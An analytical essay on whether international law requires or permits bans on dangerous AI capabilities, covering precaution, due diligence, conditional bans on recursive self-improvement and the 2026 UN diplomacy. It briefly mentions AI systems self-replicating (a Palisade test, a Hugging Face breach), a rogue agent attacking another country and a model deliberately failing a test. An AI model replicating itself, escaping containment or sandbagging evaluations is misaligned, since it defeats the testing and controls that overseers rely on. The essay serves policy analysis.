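In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company obtained a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Opponents called it terminator technology. In 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field tests of such plants until adequate scientific data could justify them, and in 2006 they reaffirmed this. No company has sold the seeds, but the recommendation is only part of the reason. Monsanto, the largest company involved, had publicly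 promised in 1999 not to sell them, and India and Brazil passed laws against them. Not using the seeds may also have had a drawback, since they could have helped stop modified genes from spreading to wild plants, a risk that worried many of the same campaigners.

In 2010 the parties turned to geoengineering, large-scale intervention to counteract climate change, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Citing the precautionary approach, they invited governments to prevent any such activity that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting, provided that researchers needed specific data and assessed the effects beforehand.

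This decision has several features that would suit an AI ban, including a research exemption and a stated condition for lifting the restraint. But the parties didn't name anyone to judge when the scientific basis had become adequate, and the full effects of reflecting sunlight would be visible only at a scale the decision rules out. The decision is also not binding. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons in Mexico that carried sulphur dioxide, without permission, and Mexico responded by announcing its own ban.

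### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to address the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They say that precaution now applies beyond environmental law, since governments have written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food. They add that its purpose was always to protect people, because the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". In their view, enough AI experts are alarmed to show a threat of irreversible damage. They use the seabed opinion to argue that precaution is required, not just permitted, since a state that ignores a plausible risk fails in due diligence.

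The second half of their argument concerns the right to life. The UN's Human Rights Committee says this right requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them. The threat can be natural, as in 2008, when the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right by failing to protect a town from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues prefer this route because human rights bodies already hear complaints, while it might be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over a dispute about AI. The duty would fall on states, which would then have to control companies.

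They concede that the strong version lacks sufficient international support, but think it suits AI because developers have most of the information about their own systems. They argue that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms. This goes much further than the rest of their case. Nobody fully understands any large AI model, so the rule would block nearly every release. Like the EU's AI Act, however, it would leave laboratory tests largely unrestricted.

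Other international lawyers reached similar conclusions about urgency in September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for slower development. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, said in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that human rights law obliges states to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. She thought lawyers could turn any red line that politicians agreed on into fairly watertight rules, but that the political will was missing. The arguments over "projectiles" in 1899 and "embryo" in 2001 suggest that drafting such rules would be harder than she thought.

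In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton say that AI leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI (Koh and Walton, 2026). Lawyers can accept that conclusion without settling whether international law already requires states to take precautions, since governments may negotiate a treaty at any time.

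El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, an opinion article from the same month, applies Principle 15 to AI and discusses whether a customary rule is forming. Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The article cites the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and several sets of voluntary principles. These show growing activity, but states usually choose voluntary principles to avoid a legal duty.

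### From pollution to software

The argument for extending these duties to software starts from how general they are. An article on the legal website Just Security argues that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new technology, and notes that the ICJ applied the rules on force to all weapons. Another Just Security article says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop AI agents on their territory, and to prevent or reduce the harm those agents might do abroad. The qualifier is appropriate because the closest existing work on software describes a narrower duty.

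In the Tallinn Manual, legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* compares the climate opinion with their conclusions. The experts recognised a due diligence duty for cyberspace, but only where a state has actual knowledge of an operation and the level of harm is high. They found no duty to prevent operations or monitor for them. Under this approach, a government must act when it learns that a rogue AI agent is attacking another country from its data centres, but it does not have to inspect the laboratory beforehand. Under the environmental standard, it would have to assess the risk in advance.

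Part of the difference lies in what is being regulated. A pulp mill stays where a government licensed it and discharges waste that inspectors can sample. A cyberattacker may route an operation through computers in a dozen countries whose governments know nothing about it, and a duty to prevent every such attack could push governments into monitoring all internet traffic. Developing a leading AI model is more like running the mill, because it takes large data centres that a government can find and license. Luo (2026) therefore proposes a middle course, in which governments have a legal duty of due diligence and fulfil it by controlling computing power. The comparison with the mill fails for small open-weight models.

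Environmental due diligence also relies on decades of treaties, shared standards and scientific reports that help judges decide what reasonable care requires. Few of these exist for AI, although the UN's scientific panel has begun to produce scientific reports.

Human rights law would avoid the comparison with pollution, but it is hard to apply to harm that crosses borders. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little to protect its residents from climate change. The same day it rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against about thirty other countries, because countries generally owe human rights duties only to people within their own jurisdiction. An AI disaster that began in California could harm people in Portugal, and on this reasoning they could not bring a claim against a foreign government in that court. The court also has no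 authority over the United States or China, which host most leading AI companies. China has not ratified the main UN treaty protecting the right to life, and the United States has not accepted individual complaints under it, so litigants would find these two states especially hard to sue.

Even if the duty of due diligence applied to AI capabilities that do not yet exist, it would require states to take suitable steps and let them choose which. A government that did nothing about a plausible and serious risk would breach the duty. But it might still meet the duty without banning a capability, for example through compulsory testing, licences, security rules for laboratories or a requirement to report incidents.

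### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle "threatens to be paralyzing". Because every option carries some risk, the principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. The government feared for people's health and for its exports, but refusing food during the shortage was also dangerous. Aid agencies found other supplies. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet presents the same conflict, since both the intervention and the warming it would reduce might do harm. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) analyses competing interpretations of what the customary duty to prevent harm implies for that technology.

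Critics of AI regulation apply the point to the benefits that would be lost. The American law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk, and would postpone regulation until officials know more. The R Street Institute (2023), an American free-market think tank, also warns of falling behind rivals. It argues that global bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing.

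Sunstein made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He accepted precaution in these cases and called this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. He thought regulators then need less evidence and should leave a large margin of safety, while choosing the cheapest means. Druzin and colleagues conclude that his work supports action on AI.

This is a better reply to McGinnis than to R Street. Medicines that arrive late are a grave loss but not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense. An enemy gaining decisive military power because other states had stopped could be a catastrophe. Stopping and continuing would then both carry a risk to which nobody can assign a probability, and Sunstein's exception gives no reason to prefer either.

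Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a lead gained by dropping safety rules does not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that clear rules often help companies innovate. His evidence weakens the case for racing, but also the case for a ban that binds only some countries, since capabilities that spread within months would soon appear in countries outside the ban.

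Sunstein's objection is strongest against proposals to stop all AI development. It is weaker against a narrow ban, such as one on agents that install themselves on strangers' computers, because an army that obeyed the ban would lose little that its rivals could use safely.

### How much evidence a ban needs

Courts that apply precaution still ask for evidence. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify an immediate ban. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court upheld the ban on the basis of other studies, but said governments could not rely on "mere conjecture". The judges in the hormone case had similarly refused to count the theoretical uncertainty that always remains as a risk.

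Autonomous replication meets this standard more easily now than in March 2024, when the Beijing signatories had no published demonstration to cite. The Palisade test and the Hugging Face breach are at least plausible indications of a risk, though neither is evidence of lasting spread.

The evidence that AI could cause human extinction consists largely of expert opinion. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* collects statements by people inside the companies, including the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. These people count as qualified sources, and some speak against their employers' commercial interest. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, like the one-in-a-million figure in the hormone case, and a court might dismiss it for the same reason. Druzin and colleagues would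 answer that waiting for better proof of extinction makes no sense. They cite the representative of the small island states, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to climate negotiators in 1991.

That reply is a persuasive case for acting, but not for any particular measure. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is good evidence for stricter isolation of AI systems during tests. A government that cited the breach to justify banning every model able to copy itself would have to explain why isolation was not enough, because Principle 15 requires measures to be cost-effective.

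## Self-improving AI: bans that take effect at a measured threshold

Governments that accept the case for precaution still have to decide when a capability is close enough to ban. By autumn 2026 campaigners were asking this mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. The Beijing statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines both mention self-improvement alongside replication, but self-improvement is harder to recognise. A tester can check for replication by looking for a running copy on another machine, whereas self-improvement has no such visible starting point because AI already does part of the work. Some large technology companies say that AI writes a substantial share of their code, while people still set the research goals and approve the next training run.

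The Beijing wording permits this, since people both approve the work and assist with it. A developer would cross the line as its staff withdrew from the research, which may not happen on any single day. One response is a conditional ban, which governments agree to now but which takes effect only when testers measure a stated capability.

### How AI researchers saw red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about the automation of their own profession. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

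Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Company researchers said that, working on the inside, they had seen earlier doubts proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

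Opinion on red lines was also split, but not simply between companies and universities. Field and colleagues quote seven people, five of whom work or used to work at a leading AI company and two of whom work for non-profits. Most of the seven had doubts about red lines, so people who believe self-improvement is near don't necessarily support a ban. However, the quotations don't measure how common each view was or show what the academics thought.

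One complaint was about timing. A former company researcher said that lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development", but that lines set too late would be useless when needed. A current company researcher expected that AI might reach some threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", so a ban would have stopped useful work for nothing. Both repeated the claim about lost benefits, but the first also conceded the main argument for acting quickly.

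The other complaint was that, as a forecaster at a non-profit put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Several researchers, for example, would watch the length of task that AI can finish, and one wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours. Such a test is easy to specify, but a model could pass it by writing software for a week without being able to tell a promising experiment from a worthless one. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. A line based on coding might therefore take effect too soon, and there is no agreed way to measure research judgement, which would be closer to the danger.

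Almost everyone favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. Some wanted this instead of red lines, but a conditional ban also needs transparency, because somebody has to notice when a developer reaches the threshold. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, where outsiders would not see them. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss these systems, and the EU's AI Act may miss them too.

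The study's sample was small and not random, one person devised the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study also used an unusual definition of a red line. Participants heard that it meant a limit that should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments. That is closer to a conditional ban than to a permanent prohibition, so the participants' complaints apply to conditional bans too.

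### From if-then commitments to a draft treaty

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, described rules of this kind as "if-then commitments". A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help from it.

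A ban that takes effect at a measured threshold answers two of the three claims in the prematurity objection. People who think a harm is speculative can sign, because the rule restricts little if the ability never appears. It also limits the lost benefits, since developers can continue as before until a test shows the ability. People can accept the same rule whether they expect AI to stall or accelerate. The claim about definitions remains, because the parties still have to specify what to measure and what result triggers the ban.

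Companies had already begun to write such rules. Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The 16 developers that made the Seoul promise in 2024 also said that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds and tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on the best way to model these risks, partly because the methods used for nuclear plants assume that engineers can list the possible failures in advance.

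The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave the decision to governments. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to do this range from 2028 to 2033.

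The treaty would prohibit using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, and require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22. The prohibition would start at a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and that developers could already download. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

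A model cannot evade a limit on computing power by failing a test on purpose. But such limits, like the EU's, become less effective as training methods improve, so the drafters would also restrict some research on algorithms.

The limits would apply as soon as the treaty took effect, whatever AI could do by then, so the full agreement is not a conditional ban. But an appendix describes stages for moving to it from present arrangements, and governments could turn those stages into a conditional ban by tying each one to a test result. They might begin with registration and inspections, and agree in advance that the limit on training would start when AI systems could complete a specified research project without help. This would suit governments that doubt the danger. The drafters would probably object that it relies on somebody recognising the last safe moment.

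### Rewriting the promise as the threshold approaches

A conditional promise is easy to make while the condition is far from being met, so signing one is weak evidence of what the signatory will do when keeping it starts to require sacrifices.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company had a reason, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But competition is the normal state of the industry, so the new condition removes the pause when people are most likely to need it. Anthropic made the change by its own decision, just as it and OpenAI had earlier loosened their rules on replication.

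A treaty would weaken the competitive excuse, because rivals would have made the same promise. The drafters of the 2025 treaty estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think even a joint American and Chinese halt would need worldwide enforcement, because developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. A party to a treaty can't rewrite the text alone, although it can leave. Russia and France turned against the ban on balloon bombing once they had airships, and a government whose companies were about to automate AI research would have at least as strong a motive to turn against a ban on it.

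Drafters could make the ban harder to rewrite by letting an independent body decide whether a developer has reached the threshold, and having the ban then start without another vote. The ozone treaty's scheduled cuts similarly went ahead unless a large majority cancelled them. A lower warning threshold would also help, by bringing governments together before any of them had a finished system to protect.

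### The autumn of 2026

In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement at once until researchers had made it safe, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. A week later, on 21 September, leaders meeting at the UN issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. Its original list of supporters has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

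The leaders wanted compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could verify standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This resembles an if-then commitment, but the agreed response to a crossed threshold is a meeting. The leaders named no threshold and did not mention self-improvement. Their caution probably helped to attract signatures, and a body with the power to call a meeting could later gain other powers.

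Three days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked for more, calling on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Two of the three organisations that launched the Global Call helped to issue it, and 22 organisations had signed it by 28 September. The statement objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and calls on governments to turn those limits into one threshold that independent experts would verify. It also calls for an authority that can enforce the rules inside companies as well as on released products, which would close the gap that worried the interviewed researchers. Starting from the companies' own limits would spare negotiators years of argument over definitions, but companies can loosen those limits before negotiators adopt them.

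The president of the Future of Life Institute went further in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), asking every country to halt the development of self-improvement and other dangerous capabilities. A limit above a threshold depends on the test, while a halt depends on deciding which research counts as self-improvement. One researcher in the interview study noted that the term is loose enough to include a compiler, an ordinary program that translates code and makes it faster.

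France brought the subject to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). For the models themselves, he proposed common testing standards, verification and incident reports.

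The United States answered with the prematurity objection. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," said Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as quoted in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Alfred Thayer Mahan had said much the same about gas shells in 1899, but he was willing to vote once he had the facts. Kratsios also raised an objection that better understanding would not remove, because it concerns who makes the rules. He told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). On 29 September, American technology executives signed an accord at the White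 House to "self-police" their work, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

China took the opposite position in the Council, where its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He was not offering to stop at a particular capability, and China gave up nothing by supporting rules that the United States was certain to refuse.

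The US and Chinese governments found it easier to deal with each other directly. On 25 September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' versions of the announcement, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A conditional ban needs both a test and a consequence tied to the result. If American and Chinese officials agreed on the same tests, they could later add the consequence, though neither government has said that it wants to.

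Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Like their earlier agreement on nuclear launches, this one restricts a use of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump repeated that he would not allow any global regulation of AI.

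Ten days earlier Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had won the support of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for a joint text on independent evaluation. The companies committed to providing ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

By late November governments had produced neither the General Assembly resolution nor the ministers' statement that the Global Call's organisers wanted by the end of 2026. The leaders' statement of September came closest, but it proposed exploring an institution, not negotiating a ban. On 24 November António Guterres called for safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)), which moved the target to the end of 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet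 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but the public accounts of their talks mention incidents and military decisions, not limits on AI capabilities.

### When acting now beats waiting

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a capability turns out to be harmful with probability p, and a successful ban would prevent harm L. A ban agreed now would hold with probability e, and one agreed after people had recognised the harm would hold with probability l. If the capability is harmless, an early ban that holds forfeits a benefit B, unless a review lifts it, which happens with probability r.

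In the harmful case, acting now prevents eL on average and waiting prevents lL, so the gain from acting now is the difference. In the harmless case, acting now loses B whenever the mistaken ban holds and survives review. Acting now is better when

p(e − l)L > (1 − p)e(1 − r)B

With the invented numbers p = 0.1, e = 0.6, l = 0.3, L = 100 and B = 10, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3. Without review, the right side is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so governments should wait. If review lifts half of all mistaken bans, the right side falls to 2.7, so governments should act. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

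| Assumptions | Gain from acting now | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 3 | 5.4 | Wait |
| Review lifts half of mistaken bans | 3 | 2.7 | Act now |
| Same review, but a fifth of the benefit is lost before it | 3 | 3.24 | Wait |
| No review, but a narrow ban that costs only 2 | 3 | 1.08 | Act now |
| No review, and a late ban never holds | 6 | 5.4 | Act now |
| Review lifts half, and a late ban is as likely to hold as an early one | 0 | 2.7 | Wait |

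The formula leaves out benefits lost before a review, and the third row shows that even a modest loss can reverse the answer. It also assumes that a late ban comes only if people recognise a real harm, but governments might panic later and ban something harmless, so waiting carries a risk too. It treats every ban as a complete success or failure, although most historical bans were something in between.

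The formula can also describe a conditional ban. Suppose the test would wrongly trigger the ban for one harmless capability in five. Even without review, the loss from acting now then drops from 5.4 to 1.08. But a test can also miss a dangerous capability. If it misses a fifth of them, and governments do nothing else in those cases, the chance that the early ban works falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and the gain falls to 1.8, which still exceeds the loss. If the test misses half, the chance falls to 0.3, the same as for a late ban, and the gain disappears. Signatories may also rewrite the ban as the threshold approaches. If they abandon their promise this way half the time, the early ban is, on these numbers, worth no more than waiting.

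People who fear human extinction would set L far above 100, and the left side would then exceed the right for almost any p. Critics can fairly say that the choice of L determines the answer, but this is not true when e equals l. In that case, governments could ban the capability just as effectively after seeing the harm, so the gain from acting early is zero however terrible the harm would be.

So the argument depends heavily on whether a late ban would be harder to get or to keep. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, which would raise l. American opposition already keeps e low. But a crisis helps only if people survive it with control of the technology and time to negotiate, and self-improvement could shorten that time. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild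 crisis of this kind. Within four months, governments had produced joint statements, a warning channel and promises of testing, but no ban.
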